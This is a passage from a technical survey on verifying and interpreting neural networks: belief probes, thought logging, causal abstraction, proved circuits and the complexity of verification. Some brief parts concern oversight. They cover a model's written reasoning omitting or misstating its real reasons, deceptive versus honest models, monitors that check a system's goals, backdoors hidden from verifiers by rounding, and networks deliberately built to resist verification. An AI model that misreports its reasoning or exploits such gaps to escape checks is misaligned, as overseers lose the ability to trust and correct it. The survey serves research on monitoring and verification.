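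Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Accuracy must be measured on statements that people know to be true or false and that the model has had a fair chance to learn. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe them, but rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test. Their standards could therefore miss a well-organised but false view of the world in a model trained on unusual data.

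Levinstein and Herrmann also show that accuracy alone is not a sufficient standard. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that classified statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" with over 80 per cent accuracy on a dataset of common facts. None of their datasets included negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The probes were therefore detecting something other than truth. The CCS probes also gave unstable answers when a sentence was rephrased with a negation.

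Uniformity is a more practical requirement. If truth has one direction in activation space for cities and a different one for medicine, a probe trained on cities won't reveal what the model takes to be true about medicine. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported some evidence of this problem in 2023, finding that the direction could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might keep track of truth in this piecemeal way and would then have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of belief that people could use to examine it on a new subject.

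The standard of use is the hardest to state because the right effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from an accurate belief about where some money is, but they would give different answers when asked. For simple tasks, one can alter the state and observe the output, but doing this properly requires specifying both the computation and the state.

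Whether a network uses a representation can also depend on the task. Kenneth Li and colleagues changed an Othello network's activations from those that encode a black disc to those that encode a white one. This led the network to choose moves suited to the altered board, which is evidence that it uses its representation of the board to choose moves. But when Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello transformer further on new tasks, it made no more use of the board than one with random weights. A specification that says only "the network uses its representation of the board" leaves out what the network uses it for.

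The standards also help assess what researchers have called beliefs. The belief states that Shai and colleagues found in small transformers were accurate, and coherent because they were lists of probabilities, but the evidence doesn't show that the transformers used them. For the truth probe on Llama-3-8B, the evidence covers only accuracy.

### Thought logging

A belief is only one of the attitudes a system might have towards a proposition. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that people need to know a system's other attitudes too. A model that represents "members of this group are often refused loans" might hold it as a belief about the world or as a goal, with very different consequences. A list of active concepts is even less informative, since "kill" and "humans" would be active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans".

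His long-term aim is thought logging, a system that takes a full description of an AI system's computation, plus relevant facts about its environment, and lists the AI's attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

Such a log entry has the form of a predicate with four arguments: the attitude, the proposition, its strength and the time. Temporal formulas like those in the previous section could use this predicate. For example, a monitor might check that the system never adopts "the user sends money" as a goal after judging "the user is being deceived" to be likely. The formula would be easy to write, but nobody knows how to compute its predicates reliably.

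A log of a system's beliefs and other attitudes cannot be complete. Someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a full log would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only attitudes that are active at the time, which in a network would be in the activations, and not those merely stored in the weights. Another option is to record only the most significant attitudes, or those that match a query.

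He reviews the existing methods and finds that each provides part of what a log needs. Probes can detect propositions, but someone has to train one for each proposition on labelled examples. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced this work by combining probes. One detects names, another detects countries, and a third matches names to countries, so together they can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The vocabulary still has to be fixed in advance. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals, because nobody has a set of activations labelled with the model's true goals.

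Sparse autoencoders re-encode activations in a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once, and don't need a list of concepts in advance. The largest autoencoder in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time, and just under half seemed interpretable. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, for example. But most of these units correspond to concepts at best, and a log of active concepts doesn't record how they combine. Chalmers also points out that a unit for sycophancy may be active because the model is flattering someone, and a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

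Written reasoning is the part of a log closest to the right format, because it consists of sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities. It is also the least trustworthy part, since it can contain the wrong reasons for an answer or omit the reasons, as Astra's often does.

### Arguments about ascribing attitudes

The main argument for examining a language model's internal states is that the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly with models. Economists infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, assuming that they want the money. A model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it. But researchers can record every activation, change any of them and restart the model from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein made this argument in 2024, when they could still say that models did no long-term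 planning. Agents that spend hours on coding or hacking tasks produce much more behaviour to interpret, so the contrast between models and people is now less sharp.

Sceptics such as Murray Shanahan argue that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth about some things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because it helps with prediction. This answer defeats the claim that models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they do. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if no internal state meets their standards, ascribing beliefs to models probably won't be very useful.

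Others object that only a system with a mind can believe or want anything. Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by proposing "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has one in this sense, since it represents the current temperature and aims at another. The proposal suits formal specification, which needs a fixed meaning for "goal" more than a theory of minds. But if a thermostat qualifies, an engineer learns very little from the word "goal" alone. Attributing a goal to a system is useful because of the predictions that follow, for example that the system will act in ways that it represents as achieving the goal.

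A more practical difficulty is that models often give different answers when a question is reworded. Chalmers replies that people make mistakes too, that a model which always gives the same wrong answer may well have a false belief, and that a model whose answer changes with the prompt may have no settled belief. A specification can allow for unsettled cases by giving its predicate three values, "believes", "disbelieves" and "neither", but someone still has to decide how much variation counts as "neither".

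The weights and the input already determine everything a network computes, so one might also do without attitudes. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but he defends attitudes because people can understand them and because they capture what many different computations have in common. For example, two networks with no matching units could both have the goal of winning a game of chess, and a specification in terms of activations would have to describe each separately.

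Externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, raises the objection with the most direct consequences for a formula about activations. Suppose a model has the same activations in a simulated hacking exercise and in a real attack, and in both cases it represents "this server is vulnerable". "This server" is a simulated machine in the exercise and a company's computer in the attack, but no formula that mentions only activations can distinguish the two cases. Chalmers suggests either adding facts about the environment to the log or restricting the log to content that depends only on the internal state, such as "the server I am connected to". The second option would let a monitor work from activations alone, but the monitor would log the same content in both cases.

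## How can one specify the computation inside a network?

Because a network can hold information that it doesn't use, a true formula about its hidden states may leave open how it reaches its output. Take two networks that add three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. Both compute the same four hidden units:

h1 = x + y, h2 = z, h3 = x, h4 = y + z.

Network C outputs h1 + h2, and network D outputs h3 + h4. For every input, the two networks have the same hidden activations and the same output, so any formula about those values is true of both or false of both, even though C uses h1 to compute its output and D gives h1 a weight of zero.

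Here anyone can find the difference by reading four weights. A large network's weights are too numerous and too tangled for that. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) therefore proposes changing the activations and comparing the effects with a simple algorithm's predictions.

### An algorithm, a translation and an intervention

Causal abstraction defines when a network implements an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from the others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the rest follow from their rules.

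Suppose the algorithm computes S = x + y, copies z into a variable w, and outputs S + w. An alignment assigns a separate group of the network's units to each variable of the algorithm, leaves some units out, and states how to translate each group's activations into a value. For network C, S is h1, w is h2, and the alignment ignores h3 and h4. Let τ be the translation of network states that results, and let ω be the matching translation of interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

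τ(state of the network under i) = state of the algorithm under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. For example, if we run network C on (1, 2, 3) but set h1 to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12, and the translated state is S = 9, w = 3 and output 12. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm gives the same state.

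In a large network, nobody knows in advance which activations represent 9, so researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input, copy the activations at one location, and insert them into a run on a base input. With Geiger and Lu's base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm takes S = 9 from the source and z = 3 from the base, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

| Run | Hidden state | Output of C | Output of D |
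|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | (3, 3, 1, 5) | 6 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | (9, 6, 4, 11) | 15 | 15 |
| Base with h1 from the source | (9, 3, 1, 5) | 12 | 6 |

Network C agrees with the algorithm and network D doesn't. The test can separate them because no input produces the state (9, 3, 1, 5).

### From sampled swaps to all swaps

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure how faithful an algorithm is to a network. The adders have 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million pairs of base and source. When we swap h1, network C scores 100 per cent. Network D scores 6.7 per cent, because it agrees with the algorithm only when the two inputs have the same x + y. If a variable instead has two equally common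 values, half of all random swaps leave it unchanged, so a network that solves the task but ignores the variable still scores at least 50 per cent.

Running all million pairs proves that h1 plays the role of S in network C. A similar check of h2 and w completes the proof that the algorithm is an abstraction. Nobody can run all pairs of texts through a language model, so researchers estimate accuracy from a sample. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) therefore counts each agreement as evidence for the algorithm. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) aims for "anytime-valid" evaluation, whose statistical guarantees hold even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and decides when to stop.

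For small networks, a verifier can check every swap, even when the inputs are real numbers. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query cannot set a hidden activation directly, but an engineer can build a larger network that includes the swap. For network C, the larger network would take a base and a source as inputs, compute the hidden layer for each, and then compute the output from the source's h1 and the base's other hidden units. The claim about the intervention then becomes a claim about the larger network's inputs and outputs, namely that the output always equals x′ + y′ + z, where x′ and y′ come from the source and z comes from the base.

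Results on trained networks tend to be partial. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not". BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent right, and a recurrent network got 46 per cent. Swaps showed that BERT, but not the recurrent network, partly followed the structure of the logical procedure that had produced the labels.

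### Variables spread over several units

So far each variable has had its own unit, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example in which two variables share units. Their model takes two binary values, rotates the pair by 20 degrees as if it were a point on a plane, and computes "and" from the rotated pair. Swapping one of the rotated numbers would disturb both original values. To change only one value, one can rotate the pair back, swap one coordinate, and rotate forwards again.

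In general, researchers apply a reversible alignment map φ to the hidden state, swap some of the new coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search, the standard way of finding φ, trains it by gradient descent until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because the training examples contain the algorithm's outputs, a flexible enough φ might learn to produce those outputs whatever the network does.

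### Almost any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can happen. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
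5. The network solves the task on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is an abstraction of the network, for interventions that use values from other runs.

The proof constructs φ layer by layer. Since no two inputs share a hidden state, each state identifies its input. φ can therefore compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and put it in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates preserve everything else. After a swap, the inverse of φ returns a hidden state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. φ thus carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to map different inputs to different states and turn a suitable state into an output.

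The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. But the theorem shows only that a suitable φ exists. Finding it could require complete knowledge of the network, so the researchers also tested whether ordinary training finds such maps.

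One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tried to align the algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training. Yet with a flexible non-linear φ, the alignment was perfect for models of every size with random initial weights. An eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect alignment accuracy for the largest model throughout training, although that model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

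A smaller network gave a similar result. Its task was to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Before any training, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent on this yes-or-no task. These untrained networks violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't predict their scores. In practice the scores are more worrying than the theorem, because networks that can't do the task, and so aren't carrying out an algorithm that solves it, still passed the test.

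However, the experiments didn't match every algorithm. One that copies the first object before comparing stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for it.

### Several explanations of one network

Even simple maps can support conflicting explanations. Sutter and colleagues report that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

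Network D is a small example. It adds x to y + z, and swapping h4 confirms this for every pair of inputs. But now define a new coordinate

u = h3 + h4 − h2,

which always equals x + y, and let it replace h4. On the base (1, 2, 3), u is 3, and on the source (4, 5, 6), it is 9. Putting 9 into the base run and translating back gives h4 = 9 + 3 − 1 = 11, so D outputs 1 + 11 = 12. That is what the algorithm "add x and y first" predicts, and the same calculation works for all million pairs. By this test, D adds x and y first and also adds y and z first.

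The formula about u is true of D, but it doesn't describe how D normally gets its answer. The alignment map performs the subtraction that extracts x + y, and the new coordinate relies on h2, which D doesn't use. Setting h2 to zero would leave all of D's ordinary outputs unchanged.

### What would make a match informative?

Most researchers restrict φ to linear maps, often to rotations, because they hypothesize that networks encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model with a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. The general theorem does not apply under this restriction. The restriction also changed the Pythia results. Linear maps aligned almost perfectly only after the 410-million-parameter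 model had finished training.

But the map used to find x + y in network D was linear, and in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found comparable maps in language models. They start with a thought experiment in which a language model has an extra unit that is −1 after a masculine subject and 1 after a feminine one. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output. A linear map can still combine it with a direction in the hidden state that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then turns "The man next to the counter is" into "The man next to the counter are". The swap seems to show that gender controls the number of the verb, but only the map connects gender and number.

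Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another changes the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. They also trained such a map on an ordinary model, Pythia-1b, and found the same nonsensical link between gender and verbs.

A more plausible algorithm is harder to dismiss. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B has an internal variable for the carry, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. The model gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but earlier work had failed to align this variable using rotations. Sutter and colleagues succeeded by allowing a rotation followed by any invertible linear map on only two coordinates.

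Three findings suggest that the model doesn't add this way. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The researchers could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 on average. The small drop is strong evidence but not proof, since models can compensate for a missing component.

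Another reply is to require that a map work on new kinds of input, which catches maps that behave like lookup tables. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models, so the result depends heavily on how different the test inputs are. A false connection between two real directions can also generalise well, as in *Parasite Features*, where the maps passed tests on held-out data.

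One can also penalize a map for its complexity. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps could align it, which suggests that the model was learning to do computation that φ had done at the start. A researcher could therefore report the accuracy at each level of complexity and compare it with the accuracy for the same network before training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers studying probes faced the same choice between simplicity and accuracy and never settled it. They know of no principled way to weigh a few more points of accuracy against another layer in φ.

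The strength of a formal specification depends largely on whether it fixes the alignment map φ or only requires that some φ exists. If φ can be any function, requiring only that some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network rules out almost nothing. A network can fail the specification if it fixes the map, the inputs and the interventions. The specification can also add requirements that network D would violate under the map for u, such as that zeroing a unit that the map reads must change some ordinary output.

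### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

A description of a mechanism can also be useful in proofs, even if other descriptions fit equally well. Either description of network D leads to a valid proof that it outputs x + y + z. The exclusion property was similarly useful for network A, where it lowered the proven limit on the output from 20 to 10.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea by trying to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The most direct proof runs the model on every possible list and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four entries, each from 64 possible numbers.

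Suppose we know that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. For each of the 4,096 pairs of a largest number and a competitor, we could then calculate how far the competitor could push the model towards a wrong answer. For lists of four, we would assume that all three competitors are as harmful as possible. If the right answer still scores highest, we have proven the model correct on every list that calculation covers. If not, we have to count those lists as possible errors, even though the model may get them right. The proof is much shorter, but the bound it gives may be well below the true accuracy.

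Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that used different amounts of understanding of the model. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound a proof establishes can measure the quality of an explanation. If an explanation leaves out something important, the proof must assume the worst case for the missing part, which loosens the bound.

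This also explains why the method is hard to extend. An explanation usually captures the main pattern in the weights and leaves a remainder with no obvious structure. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0, and 100 leftover terms could each raise or lower that lead by 0.02. If their signs are random, their combined effect is typically about 0.2, and the right answer stays ahead. But a proof has to allow for every term lowering the lead, by 2.0 in total, so it fails. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle. Their models were single-layer and attention-only, and their proofs led to no new insight into how the models worked. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

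### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think produces some behaviour. To test a circuit, they keep its components running and fix the others at constant values, such as zero. In network C, h1 and h2 form a circuit that reproduces every output when h3 and h4 are set to zero. In network D, h3 and h4 form such a circuit when h1 and h2 are set to zero. Tests usually compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs.

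Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They require that, for every input v in a region around some example images,

‖ circuit(v) − network(v) ‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest difference they accept. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one model with a shared input and ask the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. They compared these circuits with ones found by the same search using sampled inputs. The components were single units for MNIST and image filters for the other datasets:

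| Dataset | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits within δ throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The search rejects any circuit that might exceed δ, so all the proved circuits stay within it. Most sampled circuits failed on some input close to the images used to find them. The proved circuits had one to three more components on average, and finding them took thousands of times longer.

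Fixing the omitted components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in a normal run. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove another kind of guarantee, which holds for any activations of those components that inputs from a given region can produce. Circuits found using zeros or average values met this guarantee in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases. The circuits proved to meet it were about the same size.

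Researchers usually want the smallest circuit, and removing components one at a time may not find it. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by "exclusive or", which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The first component is b, the second and third are both a, the fourth and fifth are both "a exclusive or b", and the sixth is always 0. The whole network computes b, and so do the first three components alone. Removing any one of those three breaks the circuit, but removing the second and third together leaves a circuit that still computes b. The search can get stuck because adding a component to a working circuit can break it.

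This provably can't happen under a stricter test, which combines both guarantees, uses a region of replacement activations at least as broad as the input region, and assumes that activations from different runs can be freely combined. The same search then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed. There can be more than one such circuit. In the "exclusive or" example, the first component computes b alone, and the second and fourth compute it together, so the two circuits have no components in common.

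A proved circuit identifies components that are enough to reproduce the network's outputs within a region. It doesn't specify what those components compute, so someone still has to propose an algorithm and align it with the components. Hadad and colleagues' method also needs a verifier that can handle the whole network, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

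## How hard is it to check a property of internal states?

Proofs like those of Hadad and colleagues require a lot of computation, mainly because a ReLU unit follows one linear rule when it is on and another when it is off, and the verifier often can't determine in advance which rule applies.

### Bounds and cases

Sometimes the scope determines whether each unit is on or off. If x is between 2 and 10 in network A, h1 receives a positive number and is on, while h2 receives a negative number and is off, so the whole network is linear. If x is between −10 and 10, either unit could be on or off, which leaves up to four combinations. Each additional undetermined unit doubles the maximum number of combinations, so 30 such units give up to about 1.07 billion. A solver that handled a thousand combinations per second would need more than 12 days to check that many.

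Verifiers therefore try to avoid separate cases by calculating bounds. The simplest method passes intervals through the network layer by layer. For network A, this is the earlier calculation that gave each hidden unit a range of 0 to 10 and proved only that y ≤ 20. That bound is twice the true maximum because the intervals don't record that h1 and h2 depend on the same x. A better method keeps x in the bounds. If a unit receives a number z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

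ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU graph. For network A, it gives h1 ≤ (x + 10)/2 and h2 ≤ (10 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels, and it gets the exact bound y ≤ 10 without splitting into cases.

These bounds aren't always enough. Suppose a larger network uses h1 and h2 to compute

m = h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2),

which is the smaller of the two. In reality m is always 0, but at x = 0 the bounds allow h1 and h2 to be 5 each, so m could apparently be 5. The verifier now splits on h1:

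| Case | What follows for x | h1 | h2 | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 on | x > 0 | x | 0 | x − x = 0 |
| h1 off | x ≤ 0 | 0 | −x | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The network has three unsettled units, so there are eight combinations, but the proof needs only two cases because the sign of x also settles the other units. Practical verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting in this way. They discard a case as soon as the bounds rule out a violation, and otherwise split it further. The amount of computation depends on the number of splits needed, which can be far smaller than the number of combinations suggests.

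### When a constraint on a hidden layer helps

The exclusion property expresses the same fact as "m is always 0", but it is easier to check. A violation would require both h1 and h2 to be positive. If the verifier assumes this, the state of both units is fixed, so it doesn't need to split into cases.

A single linear programme determines whether any input produces a given on/off pattern at the first hidden layer, however many units the layer has. More generally, checking a claim about a layer requires analysing only the network up to that layer, so a claim about the third layer of a 40-layer network involves only the first three.

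A constraint on a later layer may help much less because, like the earlier pattern "k on", it can leave open whether the units before it are on or off. Constraints that contain "or" add cases. To refute "at most one of these 100 units is on", the verifier must search for an input that turns on both units in any of the 4,950 pairs. A probe with its own ReLU layers also adds units to split, but a linear probe adds no cases because its score is a weighted sum of activations.

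### Starting a proof at a hidden layer

A verifier can also skip the early layers and treat the activations at some hidden layer as free inputs. The collision-avoidance network that Gopinath and colleagues studied has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, so starting from the fifth layer's activations leaves 50 units to analyze instead of 300.

The verifier then needs a region of hidden states to search, and usually most of that region is unreachable. If the region for network A is the square in which h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 10, the reachable states are two of its edges, which have no area. In a ReLU network, the reachable states at a layer never have more dimensions than the input. The collision-avoidance network has five inputs, so a box around the activations of a 50-unit layer consists almost entirely of states that no input produces.

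A proof that succeeds over the whole box is still valid, because the box includes every reachable state. If the verifier returns a counterexample, someone has to check whether any input produces that state, which requires analysing the layers that the shortcut left out. One can often repair a failed proof by adding a constraint that all reachable states satisfy. In network A, the bounds above imply h1 + h2 ≤ 10, which rules out the false counterexample (10, 10). The constraint still allows the unreachable state (4, 3), but that doesn't prevent a proof that y is at most 10.

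Even a proof that starts at the input can cover values that no real input has. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives the example of a yes-or-no answer that a program encodes as 1 or 0. Allowing exactly those two values requires an "or", and verification then takes more computation, so users commonly allow everything from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return 0.97, which means nothing in the original problem. Similarly, each token enters a language model as one of a finite list of vectors, and a box around one of these vectors contains many points that correspond to no token.

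### What the complexity results cover

Complexity theory asks how the cost of a problem grows with its size in the worst case. A problem is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes. The known results depend on the type of network and the form of the question:

| Network | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layers only | Does some input satisfy given linear inequalities on input and output? | Solvable in polynomial time |
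| ReLU, no memory | The same | NP-complete |
| ReLU, no memory | Any combination of "for every" and "there exists" | Decidable |
| As above, with sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU | Any such combination | Unknown |
| Recurrent, ReLU hidden units, exact numbers | Does some string of any length give an output of at least ½? | Undecidable |
| Idealised transformer encoder | Does it accept any input? | Undecidable |
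| Transformer encoder with fixed-width numbers | The same | Decidable, but very hard in some cases |

Guy Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. Bollig presents their argument, which turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "X1 or X2 or X3", is satisfied. No known method solves all such puzzles in polynomial time.

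In the network, each variable becomes an input r, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3),

which is 0 if all three variables are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses. It also computes, for each input,

ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5,

which is network A's absolute value with a shift and equals 0 only when r is 0 or 1. Some input makes all these extra outputs 0 and the sum equal to the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for every verification query would therefore be a fast method for every puzzle.

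Internal properties of the same form are in the same class. The standard translation already gives every hidden unit a variable, so linear constraints on those variables keep the problem in NP, and a property of outputs is a special case. The statement "for every value v from 0 to 10, some input makes h1 equal to v" belongs in the third row of the table. A program can always decide it, but the known upper bounds for this larger class of questions are much higher. The unknown entry in the table is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's problem about arithmetic with the exponential function. A verifier can still prove particular properties of a sigmoid network by calculating bounds.

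The undecidability result for recurrent networks applies directly to hidden states, because in Bollig's construction the output is at least ½ exactly when a weighted sum of the hidden activations reaches a threshold. Therefore, no program can decide, for every such network, whether some input string takes the hidden state into a given region.

The proof relies on numbers with unlimited precision. One component stores a number p, which becomes p/2 when the network reads a 0 and (1 + p)/2 when it reads a 1. The digits of p then record the whole input, and the network can use this record to encode an undecidable question about strings. Rounding would destroy the record. If the hidden units can only be 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states and the problem is decidable. It is also decidable for strings up to a fixed length, since one can copy the ReLU network once for each step.

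Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Lange found a similar contrast for transformer encoders, which read text but don't generate it. The problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, but decidable for encoders with fixed-width arithmetic. In some of the decidable cases, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

Finding a mechanism can be as hard as checking one. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for ordinary feedforward networks, and that some stay intractable even if we limit features of the model or circuit, or accept an approximate answer. They also identified more modest questions that efficient algorithms can answer.

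### What the worst case implies for trained networks

If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no verifier can be fast on every ReLU network, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The proof uses networks whose weights encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs would produce anything similar. Engineers can also make verification easier by training a network so that simple interval bounds are tight enough to prove a chosen property.

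A trained network is not guaranteed to be easy to verify. The verifier Marabou timed out on one of Prophecy's rules for a digit classifier, even though the classifier was small. Someone who wanted to prevent verification could also build a computationally hard problem into a network.

The undecidability results are even less relevant to deployed language models, which have finite precision and a maximum text length. In principle, a program could check a property by trying every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, so decidability doesn't help in practice.

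### Competition networks and language models

The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, five outputs and the six layers of 50 units described above. Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, and Llama-3-8B has about 600,000 times as many.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP also used much larger networks, including VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. If a query lets only a few pixels change, most of the units in a huge network may stay fixed as active or inactive, which makes the query easier to check. A verifier can fail even on a tiny network when the query has a broad scope.

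Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and a year later there were 24. The organisers run every tool on standard cloud hardware, and in 2025 entrants had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. These rules make the comparison between tools fair, but the share of solved queries isn't an estimate of how often a verifier would succeed on some other network, because people propose benchmarks that they hope current tools can at least partly solve.

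The language model Llama-3-8B passes 4,096 numbers per token from each of its 32 layers to the next, or about 131 million numbers for a 1,000-token prompt. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 hidden activations. Llama's attention layers also multiply activations together, so the problem would still not be linear even if every on/off unit were fixed. No published method comes close to a complete proof about such a model's behaviour on all prompts of ordinary length.

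### When the running program rounds

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. Consider two layers that add 100 million to x and then subtract it again:

p = ReLU(x + 100,000,000), h = ReLU(p − 100,000,000).

Over the real numbers, h equals ReLU(x) for every x between −10 and 10, so a verifier can prove that h is positive whenever x is. But in 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. At x = 3, p rounds to 100,000,000 and h is 0, so the program violates the proven property. At x = 5, p rounds up and h is 8 instead of 5.

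Few trained networks contain such a large constant, but the problem also occurs outside artificial cases. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes how Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for and found inputs on which the rounded program violates a property that a verifier had proved. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Verifiers have also made the opposite error, returning counterexamples on some VNN-COMP benchmarks that didn't violate the property when the actual program ran on them.

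On/off properties seem especially sensitive to rounding errors. A change of a millionth in a unit's input can switch the unit on while hardly affecting the output. One remedy is to prove a stronger property, such as "h is at least 0.01", with a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Calculating that error requires knowing the order of operations, because (3 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 in the 32-bit format while 3 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 3. ONNX files don't specify the order in enough detail, and graphics processors may vary it. Software that runs a network can also merge neighbouring layers to save time, so the hidden values named in a specification might never exist in the running program.

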